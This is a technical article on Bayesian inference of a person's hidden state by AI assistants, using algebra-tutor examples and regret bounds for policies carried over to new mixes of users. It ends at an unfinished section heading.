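# Inferring a person's hidden state so that an AI assistant works in new situations

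## What it means for an assistant to infer a person's state

An AI assistant usually has to help people without seeing what they know, believe, remember or want. For example, two students using a tutoring program might stop at the same line of an algebra exercise and type the same question, "Why did the sign change?" One knows the procedure but has lost track of a single detail, so one sentence of explanation is enough. The other thinks that a term changes sign whenever it moves, even within one side of the equation. The same explanation would not correct this misconception, because the wrong rule gives the same result as the right one in this exercise. Since the questions are identical, the program can only infer which help a student needs from what the student has done so far and does next.

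The *human state*, z, is everything about the person that affects how they act or what helps them, such as the misconception in this example, or their knowledge, attention, memory, biases and goals. The assistant does not observe it. The *world state*, s, is the rest of the situation, here the exercise and the work entered so far, and in most models of assistance the assistant sees all of it. The *history* is everything the assistant has observed during the interaction, including its own actions, and an *assistance policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action from that history. The *starting distribution* is how often each combination of human state and world state occurs when an interaction begins. It is ρ during training and ρ′ once people use the policy, and the two may differ a lot. For example, a tutor trained largely on students who know the procedure may be used in a school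 where most students hold the misconception, and it may fail to recognise or help them.

### One turn of the problem

The usual mathematical form for such a problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It is *Markov* because the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and *partially observable* because the decision maker gets evidence about the state without seeing it. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied techniques from operations research to this kind of planning, with a robot lost in an office building as its example. A robot that acts only on its latest observation will do the same thing in every corridor that looks alike, so it needs memory, as does the tutor.

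With the tutor in the robot's place, a turn runs as follows. The interaction starts from some human state and world state, with the frequencies in ρ. The student acts, by asking a question or entering an answer, and this action is the assistant's observation. How much it reveals depends on the *response model*, the probability of each human action given the human state and the world state. If both students would ask about the sign with equal probability, the question is no evidence about which of them is asking. If the misconception makes the question more likely, the assistant should shift probability towards the misconception. Its probabilities over human states, given the history, are the *posterior*. (Much of the literature says "belief state", an awkward name where the person has beliefs too.)

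From the posterior the assistant picks an action a: explain, ask, set another exercise or wait. That action can change the world state and, since explanations sometimes work, the human state as well. The student responds with a new action u′, and the assistant updates by Bayes' rule:

b′(z′) = (1/C) · P(u′ | s′, z′) · Σ_z P(z′, s′ | z, s, a) · b(z)

Here b is the posterior before the assistant's action, b′ is the posterior after the student's response, z′ and s′ are the new human state and world state, and C is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The sum on the right spreads the probability of each earlier human state over the states it could have turned into, given the assistant's action and the new world state. The factor P(u′ | s′, z′) then weights each new human state by how probable the student's response is in that state. On the first turn there is no earlier posterior,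 so the probabilities come from ρ.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with a robot on a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, which the robot recognises when it stands there, and the other three look the same. The robot starts with a probability of one third on each of those three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west, and it does not see the goal. The probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second attempt, still without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot updates these probabilities without observing its position directly, by combining a known action with the fact that it did not see the goal. A tutor can similarly learn about a student when the student does not make an expected mistake.

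If the model is correct and the posterior is computed exactly, the posterior contains all the information in the history about the present state. It also includes the assistant's uncertainty, which affects what the assistant should do and which the single most probable state would leave out. A POMDP treats acting to change things and acting to find things out in the same way, because most actions do some of both. A question, for example, takes time and brings information. *Ask or Tell* applies this to human teachers. Participants balanced questions against instructions while helping a student build a tower of coloured blocks, and the experimenters compared their choices with those of an algorithm optimised for the equivalent POMDP. Participants favoured asking, even at an economic cost.

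### Assistance with a hidden goal

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) proposed a general model of assistance, a POMDP whose hidden state is the person's goal. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) named the resulting class of problems hidden-goal Markov decision processes. The fullest account is a 2014 journal article by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues with the same title as the 2007 paper. In it, a person picks a goal, such as a dish to cook, from a finite set at the start of an episode and keeps it to the end. The person and the assistant take turns, and the assistant sees the world state and the person's actions but not the goal. Earlier POMDP assistants were built for particular tasks. COACH, for example, prompted people with dementia as they washed their hands. As Fern and colleagues point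 out, its goal was always the same. The only hidden variable was how responsive the person was.

Because the goal does not change, the sum in the update drops out. After each action the person takes, the assistant multiplies the probability of each goal by the probability that someone with that goal would take that action, then rescales the results to sum to one. To choose its own action, it estimates each option's value under each possible goal, then averages those values, weighting each goal by its posterior probability. This shortcut assumes that the assistant will know the goal after one step, so it never values an action for the information it would provide. When several goals remain likely, the shortcut often leads the assistant to wait.

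Fern and colleagues tried the method on twelve computer science graduate students. In one game, the player crosses a grid of rooms to fetch an object and the assistant opens doors ahead of them. The assistant cut the players' actions by 51 or 55 per cent, depending on the variant. Opening doors at random would have cut them by 25 per cent, and an assistant told the goal would have cut them by 78 per cent, so inferring the goal gave roughly half the improvement over random that knowing it would have given. But the system assigned the goals and near-optimal play was easy, so the players' moves probably revealed more than everyday behaviour does.

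A test with a simulated user on 810 recorded requests to open or save files showed a smaller effect of the same kind. The assistant suggested folders, and when the user passed over them, it treated that as evidence of what the user wanted and revised its suggestions. These revisions lowered the average number of clicks from 1.32 to 1.23.

The theory in the same article shows how much an assistant depends on such evidence. Finding the best policy for a hidden-goal problem is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general method is known. But the hard cases that Fern and colleagues construct for the proof are unusual because the person's actions give practically no clue to the goal until it is too late to help. They then consider people who act competently alone, accept help when it is useful and can ignore it without losing anything. For these people, the regret of a simple one-step policy (its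 expected loss compared with an assistant that knows the goal) is at most the entropy of the goal distribution. Entropy measures how spread out the goals are, so the regret is small for a person with a few habitual goals.

### Goals, traits and changing states of mind

A goal that stays fixed for the episode is the easiest kind of human state to infer, since every action is evidence about the same goal. But a person's goal can also change while the assistant is helping, and *NOPA* (2023), a method for home assistants, models this with a transition function.

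A stable trait, such as memory capacity or a habitual bias, outlasts any one goal, so evidence about it can accumulate over many sessions. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an adviser who has to plan without knowing two sets of parameters, one for what the person wants and one for the person's biases. Traits are hard to separate from goals because a person may take a roundabout route either from poor memory of the short one or from a wish to stop somewhere on the way.

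A current belief, a lapse of attention or a half-forgotten word changes during the interaction, often because of what the assistant does. Designers of support for people with dementia had to deal with this early. *Relational Approach to Knowledge Engineering for POMDP-based Assistance Systems* (Grześ, Hoey and colleagues, 2018) builds the hidden state from a psychological analysis of the task. An analyst watches a video of someone receiving help and writes down the abilities each step requires. To open the box when making tea, the person must recall that it contains tea bags and perceive that a closed box can be opened. At any moment, the person either has or lacks each ability. The model includes the probability of keeping an ability and the probability of regaining it, each with and without a prompt. For instance, shining a light on the cup makes the person more likely to recognise it again.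 The model assigns a penalty to every prompt because the person's independence matters.

The scheme makes the strong assumption that a person omits an expected step only because they lack an ability. This assumption fails for someone who has changed their mind about tea, although a catch-all behaviour called "Other" covers some departures from the plan. Grześ and colleagues checked their models in simulations and in one real-life trial with an actor. These checks support the claim that the prompts are reasonable, but do not show whether they help people with dementia.

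Trust is another state that the assistant's own behaviour changes. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), a person supervised a robot collecting objects from shelves and could take over if a failure seemed likely. The model has two levels of trust, high and low, which shift with the robot's successes, failures and requests for help. The researchers estimated the model's probabilities from a first experiment and tested the resulting policy in a second, where it did better than the best policy that ignored trust. The trust levels they inferred from behaviour also agreed with the supervisors' own reports. Their estimates suggest that asking for help on a difficult object can raise trust.

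Teaching has the same structure. *Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning* (2016) reports that planning over a learner's changing knowledge sped up learning relative to a baseline in two concept-learning tasks. It also examines how the choice of learner model affects the teacher's actions. Brückner and Nioche (2020), in *[Re] Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, carried out a partial replication.

States that change during an interaction are the hardest to track, chiefly because evidence about them goes out of date. A student's answer from ten minutes ago shows what the student thought then. To use it now, the assistant needs a model of how the student's thinking changes. Nobody observes those changes directly, so the model has to come from behaviour or from psychological theory. A mistake in the model affects the assistant's estimate at every update, a problem that doesn't arise with a fixed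 goal because no model of change is needed. The assistant's help also makes the evidence harder to interpret, since a correct answer after a hint may mean that the student has understood or has copied the hint.

### The person as a second decision maker

*A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) combines these strands by modelling the user and the assistant as two decision makers who take turns on a shared task. Each has an internal state, partial observations and a policy. The user's hidden state can include expertise, fatigue and memory. In a vocabulary tutor, for example, the user's state is the probability of recalling each word, and the assistant sees only whether the user remembered the word it presented.

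Gori and colleagues object to the ordinary POMDP because it treats the person as part of the environment and so assumes that they will always react to the same situation in the same way. This assumption fails when people learn to anticipate an assistant or work around it. Modelling the person as a second agent makes the problem far harder to solve, so Gori and colleagues accept a compromise in which designers should think in terms of two agents, but the finished assistant will most likely solve a single-agent problem with the person as a source of hidden variables. Two families of methods model the person differently. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals or rewards that would explain observed behaviour. In an assistance game, the person and assistant share a payoff that depends on something only the person knows, and the person's whole policy determines what each action reveals,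 as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains.

An assistant can infer a person's state during use without any learning during use. Gori and colleagues call a system "adaptive" only if its policy itself changes during use. In their terms, a neural network that is trained in advance and then frozen is "reactive", even when it takes the whole history as input. Such a network can still respond differently to the two algebra students, because their histories differ after a question or two.

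### What can be new

In the mildest form of novelty, only the starting distribution changes. State transitions, the response model and the payoffs are the same in training and in use, an assumption known as *shared dynamics*. For example, more students may hold the misconception, or those who hold it may begin on harder exercises than before. The second change is easy to overlook. Fern and colleagues draw the initial world state and the goal independently, whereas a starting distribution over combinations can express that a certain misconception now occurs with a certain exercise.

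An assistant may also meet new people with the same dynamics, such as a student who was not in the training data but behaves as other students did in the same human state. Gori and colleagues describe one approach, in which the assistant represents a few types of user, such as expert and novice, infers the newcomer's type from behaviour, and predicts accordingly. If z already includes the traits that distinguish people, a newcomer is another draw from the starting distribution, so the problem is how to handle new starting states.

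People with different dynamics are a more serious problem. Suppose confused students asked questions during training, but confused students in the new school keep quiet. An assistant that still uses the old response model will take silence for understanding, and a longer history will make it more certain of its mistake. Milder differences appeared even among the twelve students in the door-opening game, some of whom kept to a fixed path whatever the assistant did. Fern and colleagues handle individual habits by revising their estimate of the user's policy after each episode, so the assistant learns during use. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* instead makes the person's biases part of the hidden state, so two people who respond differently to the same advice are represented by different values of the same unknown. The designer therefore partly decides where to draw the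 boundary between state and dynamics, but moving it helps only if the parameters cover the ways in which people really differ.

New starting states are the natural case to address first, because when the dynamics are shared, only the first-turn probabilities in the update formula change. An assistant that carried out the update exactly, and had planned for every posterior it might reach, could replace ρ with ρ′ and change nothing else. A policy trained from examples may have no separate component where this substitution can be made, because what it learned about the old mix of students can be mixed with what it learned about interpreting their answers.

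## When a trained policy carries over to new starting states

A policy trained from examples relies on what it learned from the people in its training data, even when it is used with a different mix of people. If the dynamics stay the same and no starting state is more than C times as common in use as in training, the policy's regret in use is at most C times its regret in training. The derivation is elementary and shows which assumptions a designer has to check.

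### The regret bound

To keep the formulas short, suppose that every interaction starts from the same world state, so that a starting state is just a human state z. (Where the world state varies too, read the pair (z, s) for z.) Fix a policy, and let V(z) be the total payoff it earns on average when an interaction starts from z. Let V*(z) be the same average for the state-informed benchmark, the best policy for an assistant that knows the human state. The regret from z is

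r(z) = V*(z) − V(z)

The average regret is R(ρ) = Σ_z ρ(z) · r(z) in training and R(ρ′) = Σ_z ρ′(z) · r(z) in use. Let C be the largest value of ρ′(z)/ρ(z) among the states that occur in use. Then

R(ρ′) = Σ_z [ρ′(z)/ρ(z)] · ρ(z) · r(z) ≤ C · Σ_z ρ(z) · r(z) = C · R(ρ)

The same r(z) appears in both averages because the dynamics are shared. Once an interaction starts from z, what follows depends only on those dynamics and the policy, and neither has changed. A student with the misconception therefore does as well with the tutor in the new school as a similar student did in the old one. The human state can still change during the interaction, since z is only the starting state, but the policy has to stay fixed. If the assistant keeps learning during use, V(z) changes too.

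The inequality also requires that r(z) is never negative. This holds because an assistant that knows the human state could ignore that knowledge and follow the trained policy. If r(z) could be negative, gains in some states could cancel losses in others, and the training average would hide losses that appear under a new mix. This can happen when regret is measured against the best policy that does not know the state. A policy that is optimal for the training mix then has zero regret in training, so the inequality would limit its regret under the new mix to zero. In fact, the policy can fall far short of the best policy for the new mix.

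Finally, every state that occurs in use must have occurred in training. If ρ(z) is zero, the policy's behaviour from z has no effect on its training regret. A tutor could give every student in state z the worst possible lesson and still have zero training regret, so C is infinite and there is no guarantee. Combinations can cause a similar problem. Suppose the misconception and the hardest exercises are each common in training but occur together in only one interaction in a thousand. If they occur together in 6 per cent of interactions in use, the ratio of use to training frequency is 60.

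Even with a modest C, the bound is useful only if the training regret is low, because the bound is C times that regret. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed 1, so with C = 6 the bound is useless once training regret is above one sixth. Regret can be high even when training went well, because the benchmark has access to the human state while the assistant has to infer it, and regret stays high wherever people's behaviour reveals little about that state.

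### A tutor in a new school

Take the two algebra students again. A student either holds the misconception (M) or knows the procedure (K). M makes up 10 per cent of students in training and 60 per cent in use. Before helping, the tutor watches the student work and may see a warning sign, such as a term whose sign flips as it moves within one side of the equation. The sign appears with probability 0.8 under M and 0.2 under K, since students who know the procedure also slip, and each appearance is independent of the others given the student's state. The tutor then acts once, with these payoffs:

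| Tutor's action | Student knows the procedure (K) | Student holds the misconception (M) |
|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 1 | 0 |
| Full explanation | 0.6 | 0.8 |

If p is the posterior probability of M, a brief answer earns 1 − p on average and a full explanation earns 0.8p + 0.6(1 − p). The explanation is better when p is above 1/3.

Suppose first that the tutor gets one observation. In the training mix, a warning sign raises the probability of M from 0.10 to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. This is just short of 1/3, so the best policy for the training mix gives a brief answer whether or not the sign appears. It earns 0.90 in training and the benchmark earns 0.98, so its regret is 0.08.

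In the new school the same policy earns 0.40, because it earns 1 for the 40 per cent of students who know the procedure and 0 for the rest. The benchmark earns 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.88, so regret rises sixfold, from 0.08 to 0.48. The ratio ρ′/ρ is 0.6/0.1 = 6 for M and 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 for K, so C is 6 and the rise is the largest the bound allows. The policy reaches this limit because all its regret comes from M, the state with the largest ratio. When some of the training regret comes from states whose share grew less or shrank, regret in use stays below the limit.

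The best policy for the new mix uses the warning sign. With a prior of 0.60, the probability of M is about 0.86 after a sign and 0.27 without one, so this policy explains if there is a sign and otherwise answers briefly. It earns 0.752 in use. The trained policy falls short by 0.48. Even the best policy loses 0.128 of that, because one observation isn't enough to tell which student is asking, and the other 0.352 comes from training on the wrong mix.

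### Density ratios in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed log of past interactions. Its guarantees commonly involve a density ratio, which is how often the new policy reaches a situation and takes a certain action there, divided by how often that pair appears in the log. The regret bound uses the same reweighting in an easier case, where the policy stays the same. An interaction that starts from z and produces history h then has probability ρ(z) · P(h | z) in training and ρ′(z) · P(h | z) in use. Dividing the second by the first cancels P(h | z) and leaves ρ′(z)/ρ(z), however long the interaction lasts.

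If the policy in use differs from the one that collected the data, the action probabilities no longer cancel and the density ratio can grow at every step. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) gives an example with an agent that plans using a learned predictive model. The data come from random choices between two actions, and the model's only error is to overrate one sequence of L actions. The planner picks that sequence, which has a density ratio of 2 to the power L, over a million for twenty actions. An assistant with a fixed policy avoids this problem, but it may still have seen too few of the relevant histories and actions to learn a good policy.

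An infinite ratio is less serious when the state behind it is rare. Suwandi limits the error in a policy's estimated value by adding two terms, the probability of entering a poorly covered branch and a term for prediction error elsewhere. The same device works for starting states. Choose a cut-off c, let B be the set of states whose ratio is above c, and let r_max be the largest possible regret. Then

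R(ρ′) ≤ c · R(ρ) + ρ′(B) · r_max

If a misconception that never occurred in training affects 2 per cent of the new students, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the misconception adds at most 0.02 to the upper bound on average regret. The average does not show how the affected students fare.

### The training mix as a prior

The tutor in the example made its choices by Bayes' rule, starting from the training mix. A neural network does not have to contain such a calculation, but training pushes it towards the same choices. Suppose that the assistant sees a history h and then takes one action, π(h), which pays u(z, π(h)). Its average payoff in training is

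Σ_h P(h) · Σ_z b(z | h) · u(z, π(h))

Here P(h) is the frequency of the history in training and b(z | h) is the posterior computed from ρ. Each history has its own term in the sum, so the average is highest when the policy picks, for every history, the action with the highest expected payoff under that posterior. The argument extends to longer interactions if we count later payoffs too. A policy with memory that maximises its training payoff therefore acts as if the training mix were its prior.

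Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether training produces Bayes-optimal behaviour in practice. They trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks. In a bandit task, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payouts. For each episode, the researchers drew new hidden parameters from a known distribution, for which they could calculate the optimal behaviour. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents.

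The agents' internal states matched less completely. Mikulik and colleagues learned a mapping from the memory states of one agent to those of the other and checked whether the mapped states gave the same outputs. The optimal agents could reproduce the networks' computation well, but the networks could not always reproduce the optimal agents' computation. This is probably because a network may store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as different states, although order doesn't matter when estimating a coin's bias. The researchers point out that the whole result depends on the network being able to represent the optimal policy and on training converging to it. Both conditions held for short tasks with known solutions, but they may not hold for a tutor trained on conversations.

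A policy with low enough training regret must keep some memory of the person. Since every r(z) is at least zero, the regret from any one state is at most R(ρ)/ρ(z). If students with the misconception are a tenth of the training mix, a tutor with a training regret of 0.005 has a regret of at most 0.05 on them. It can only do this well by treating the two kinds of student differently. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*. If two hidden conditions lead to the same visible situation but require different actions there, a policy that is close enough to optimal under both must arrive with memory contents that are distributed differently under each condition. Their proof doesn't assume a particular form of memory or Bayesian updating.

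If a state never appears in training, the policy's implicit prior gives it zero probability, and no amount of evidence can raise that. A tutor trained only on students who know the procedure would treat ten warning signs in a row as ten slips, and it would not become more cautious. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes optimally trained agents as "ambiguity-neutral", meaning they act in new situations as if they knew the probabilities, and proposes changes to training that make agents respond to their own lack of knowledge.

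### Choosing or replacing the prior

A designer who does not know the future mix of states can still choose the training mix. If k states are equally common in training, no ratio can exceed k, whatever the mix in use. The tutor would therefore be trained on equal numbers of M and K. With one observation, the posterior probability of M is then 0.8 after a warning sign and 0.2 without one, which leads to the same decisions as the best policy for the new school. This tutor earns 0.752 there instead of 0.40. In the old school it earns 0.892 instead of 0.90, a small loss in return for protection against the change.

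Training on a broader mix of states can do more harm when the possible states are many and training data are scarce. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) studies in-context learning, in which a model adapts to a new task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. It compares training distributions with lighter and heavier tails, where heavier tails give more weight to extreme tasks. Heavier tails helped the models identify the right task after a distribution shift, but made generalisation from the training data worse, especially when there were few data. The experiments use numerical tasks such as random processes, so they support the trade-off in principle but do not show how broad a mix of students a tutor needs.

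Another option is to supply the prior during use. Ordinary training fixes the prior in the model's weights, but the right prior may vary between groups of users. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) address this in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* by training a transformer on sequences that begin with several example datasets, all from tasks drawn from the same population, followed by the task to solve. Each sequence may come from a different population, so the model learns to infer the current prior from the example datasets. Changing those datasets changes the prior without retraining.

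In their main tests, Zhu and colleagues gave the model 20 opening datasets of 50 examples each. On linear regression, it closely matched a Bayesian method that was given the correct form of the problem but had to infer the prior from the same datasets. The model did better than that method when the population lay outside the training range and the new task had few examples. A tutor's equivalent of the opening datasets would be records of earlier students from the new school, placed before the current student's work. Regression involves no people, though, and the model did not have to choose actions that changed what it saw next.

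### How evidence outweighs the prior

With two observations, the tutor trained on the old mix does much better in the new school, even without retraining. When a student shows two warning signs, the tutor's probability of M rises to 0.64, so it explains to that student and answers the others briefly. It scores 0.701 in the new school, compared with 0.803 for the best policy for the new mix.

This follows from the odds of M, its probability divided by that of K. Each warning sign multiplies the odds by 4, and each clean observation (one without a warning sign) divides them by 4. The odds start at 1 to 9 in the old mix and 3 to 2 in the new, and the tutor should explain when they exceed 1 to 2. The tutor therefore explains under the old mix's policy when warning signs outnumber clean observations by at least two, and under the new mix's policy when there are at least as many warning signs as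 clean observations. The policies disagree only when the counts are equal or warning signs lead by one, which becomes rare as observations accumulate.

| Observations | Trained policy, value in use | Best policy for the new mix, value in use | Trained policy, regret in training | Trained policy, regret in use | Bound on regret in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.752 | 0.080 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
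| 2 | 0.701 | 0.803 | 0.043 | 0.179 | 0.259 |
| 3 | 0.644 | 0.813 | 0.042 | 0.236 | 0.252 |
| 10 | 0.863 | 0.872 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.029 |

When deployed, the trained policy does worse with three observations than with two. A lead of exactly two is impossible with three observations, so the policy explains only when all three point to the misconception. This caution helps slightly in the old mix of students, but in the new mix it leaves almost half of those who have the misconception without an explanation. By ten observations, the loss from the wrong prior has fallen below 0.01.

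*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) proves that when tasks come from a mixture of types, the posterior over the types concentrates exponentially fast as the context grows. But evidence about a changing state goes out of date, so a tutor whose students learn during the session may never collect enough current evidence to outweigh its prior.

The assistant may also have to gather the evidence itself. Suppose the tutor can make its two observations only by setting two diagnostic exercises, which together reduce the payoff by 0.04. In the old mix, the observations raise the average payoff from 0.900 to 0.937, a gain of only 0.037, so the best policy for that mix skips the exercises and answers everyone briefly. In the new school, a tutor following this policy never makes the observations that would have corrected its prior, and its payoff is 0.40.

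Training can also fail to teach an agent to ask questions that would increase its reward. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025), Kuo, Dabney and colleagues gave agents a bandit with eleven options. One of the first ten gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave at most 1, but the size of its reward indicated which option gave 5. Agents that learned only from reward struggled, while agents that also learned to predict their next observations and rewards solved the task.

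Approximation is a further weakness. Suwandi separates the error caused by a wrong prior from the error caused by imperfect learning, using an idealised predictor that averages over possible environments by Bayes' rule. If the predictor is exactly Bayesian, the total error added by a wrong prior is limited, however long the interaction lasts. For the tutor's two mixes, the extra squared error in predicting the student's responses is at most 0.75, summed over the whole interaction. For a single state, the corresponding loss grows with the logarithm of 1/ρ(z) and is about ten bits for a state found in one student in a thousand. The limit on what an approximate predictor's own error can add grows with 1/ρ(z) itself, which is a factor of a thousand for the same state.

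The difference arises because a small average error in training can be concentrated entirely on a rare state, or on the histories that reveal that state, since those are rare in training too. Suwandi proves that penalties of this size can occur, but these are worst cases and do not show that trained networks usually behave this way. De Vries, He and colleagues (2025) provide some direct evidence that agents can have trouble accumulating evidence. In *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks*, they found that agents that keep a single best estimate of the task, rather than a full distribution, were overconfident and did not satisfy consistency, the requirement that estimates settle on the truth as data accumulate.

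### Training regret on people the policy has not met

R(ρ) is an average over the whole training population, but a designer sees only a sample of it. A policy can have almost no regret on the sample by learning what worked for each recorded student, and then do badly with a new student from the same school. The error in estimating R(ρ) from the sample also grows when the mix shifts. If C is 6 and the true training regret is 0.02 above the estimate, the limit on regret in use rises by 0.12.

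Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that training on a limited sample creates a hidden state, because several environments remain consistent with what the agent saw and it cannot tell which one it is in. They call this problem an epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" because the uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge). If the prior over environments is correct, a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return in the new conditions. The best policy generally needs memory, even if the environment would be fully observable to an agent that had learned it completely.

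One of their experiments shows this with pictures of clothing. An agent guesses an image's label until it is right, losing a point for each mistake. It can learn every label in training, so a standard algorithm produces a policy that always gives the same answer to the same image. On a new image, that policy may repeat a wrong guess indefinitely. An agent that works by elimination, trying its next most likely label after each mistake, performs equally well in training and better on new images. A tutor can fail in the same way by repeating an explanation that just didn't work.

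Ghosh and colleagues also trained an ensemble of four policies on overlapping samples of game levels and penalized disagreement among them. With 200 training levels, the ensemble beat a standard method on unseen levels in three games out of four and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, the standard method's score on unseen levels fell during training until it was below that of the random policy it started from, a decline the ensemble avoided. The standard method had these problems even though the unseen levels came from the same distribution as the training levels.

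### Conditions for carrying over

A policy can therefore be expected to keep helping when the starting distribution changes if three conditions hold:

- The description of the human state is adequate, so that people with the same z respond, change and benefit in the same way in training and in use. If students with the misconception showed the warning sign with probability 0.3 instead of 0.8 in the new school, the tutor with ten observations would have a regret of about 0.46 there, far above its supposed limit of 0.03.
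- People's behaviour reveals the differences in z that call for different help, early enough for the assistant to act on them. If the warning sign were equally likely under M and K, the tutor's regret would stay at 0.08 in training and 0.48 in use after any number of observations.
- The training data cover the starting states that will occur in use, and enough of the histories and assistant actions that follow from them for the policy to learn what to do.

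## Choosing a description of the human state under which the dynamics stay the same

Whether the dynamics stay the same depends partly on the people and partly on how the designer describes the human state. If the description leaves out an important difference between students, the dynamics can seem to change at a new school when the school only has more students of one kind.

### What the state has to contain

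A description of the human state is *sufficient* if, once we know z, the world state s and the assistant's action a, nothing else about the person would improve our predictions. For every earlier history h and every group of people g,

P(s′, z′, u′ | s, z, a, h, g) = P(s′, z′, u′ | s, z, a)

and the average payoff of each action also depends only on s, z and a. The history drops out because z already includes whatever still matters from the past. The group drops out because the dynamics are shared.

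The state must therefore include every distinction that changes what the person will do or which help is best. A tutor needs to know that a student reads slowly if slow readers skip long explanations, but it can ignore the student's favourite sport. The most useful description is the coarsest one that is still sufficient. Putting a student's whole life into z would also meet the definition, but no two students would then share a state, so the training data would never cover a new student.

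### Two misconceptions under one label

Suppose the misconception in the algebra example is two separate misconceptions. Students in state M1 think every term changes sign when it moves. Students in state M2 think a minus sign stays where it is while the terms around it move. Both would rewrite 5 − x as x − 5, but they need different explanations. The reward is 0.8 if the explanation matches the student's misconception and 0 otherwise.

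The designer gives all these students a single label, M, and nine in ten of those in the training data are in M1. The tutor learns to give everyone with the misconception the explanation for M1, which earns 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 on average. In a school where only one in ten of these students is in M1, it earns 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

It seems to a designer who knows only the label M that the explanation has stopped working. If M is equally common in both schools, the ratio ρ′/ρ for M is 1, and the regret bound wrongly implies that regret will not rise. If M1 and M2 are separate states, the dynamics are the same in both schools and only the mix of students has changed. The share of students with a misconception who are in M2 has risen from 0.1 to 0.9, so C is 9. Regret on these students rises from 0.08 to 0.72, exactly the maximum the bound allows.

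The single label also distorts the response model. The probability of an action u under M is an average over the two misconceptions:

P(u | M) = P(M1 | M) · P(u | M1) + P(M2 | M) · P(u | M2)

The weights come from the starting mix, so the average changes when the mix changes. If M1 students show the warning sign with probability 0.85 and M2 students with probability 0.35, the probability for M is 0.80 in the old school and 0.40 in the new one, even though each kind of student behaves the same in both schools.

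Splitting M into M1 and M2 does not by itself help the students. If nothing they do distinguishes M1 from M2, a tutor trained on the old mix will still give them all the explanation for M1. But the designer can now see that the training data contain too few M2 students, and can look for an exercise that the two kinds of student answer differently.

### When the same state produces different behaviour

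Sometimes the dynamics really do change. In the example with states M and K, suppose teachers in the new school have drilled students with the misconception to check every line, while students who know the procedure work fast and carelessly. The warning sign now appears with probability 0.2 under M and 0.8 under K, the reverse of the training data.

The tutor with two observations still gives a full explanation only after two warning signs. In the new school, only 4 per cent of students with the misconception show two signs, so the tutor earns 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.032 on them. It gives needless explanations to 64 per cent of the students who know the procedure, and earns 0.64 × 0.6 + 0.36 × 1 = 0.744 on them. Since 60 per cent of students have the misconception, the average is 0.317. Inferring the student's state therefore makes the tutor do worse than if it ignored the warning signs and always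 answered briefly, which would earn 0.40.

More evidence makes the result worse. With ten observations, the tutor is nearly always confident and nearly always wrong, and it earns about 0.25. The regret bound doesn't hold here because r(z) differs between training and use. For the two-observation tutor, the bound is 0.259, but the actual regret is 0.563.

### Moving differences between people into the state

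The usual fix is to include stable differences in how people behave in the hidden state. Each student then has a level of knowledge and a working style, either ordinary or reversed. A student with the reversed style who knows the procedure shows the warning sign with probability 0.8 in any school, so the dynamics are again the same in every school, and only the proportions of the four combinations of knowledge and style differ.

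*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) generalizes this idea to a family of related tasks, such as swinging different bats, whose transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a, θ) depend on a vector of hidden parameters θ. The agent has a prior over θ, and θ stays fixed during a task. For any given θ, the task is an ordinary Markov decision process. For a tutor, θ might include a student's working style and speed of learning.

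Their model assumes the same reward in every task, so it cannot represent people who want different things. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs* (2020) lets hidden parameters affect the rewards as well as the transitions. When a new task arrives, the method estimates that task's hidden parameters and keeps the rest of the learned model fixed.

If no student with the reversed style appeared in the algebra tutor's training data, C is infinite even after the repair. The designer has still made progress, because the repair turns a change in dynamics into a lack of coverage, which more varied training data can fix.

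The tutor may also be unable to tell the new states apart. A student with the ordinary style who holds the misconception and a student with the reversed style who knows the procedure both show the warning sign with probability 0.8, so no number of warning signs will distinguish them. If the training data contain both styles equally often at each level of knowledge, the sign appears half the time under M and half the time under K, and the tutor can't use it to decide which help the student needs. The tutor avoids the harmful inference but also loses the useful one, so it needs another kind of evidence, such as the student's justification of a step.

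How the hidden state combines with the visible one also matters. *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2017) points out that the original method did not capture nonlinear interactions between the hidden parameters and the visible state, so training had to visit every state. It replaces the method's Gaussian processes with a Bayesian neural network that can represent such interactions. A tutor faces the same issue if a careless student makes many more slips on long exercises than on short ones.

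### The price of more hidden types

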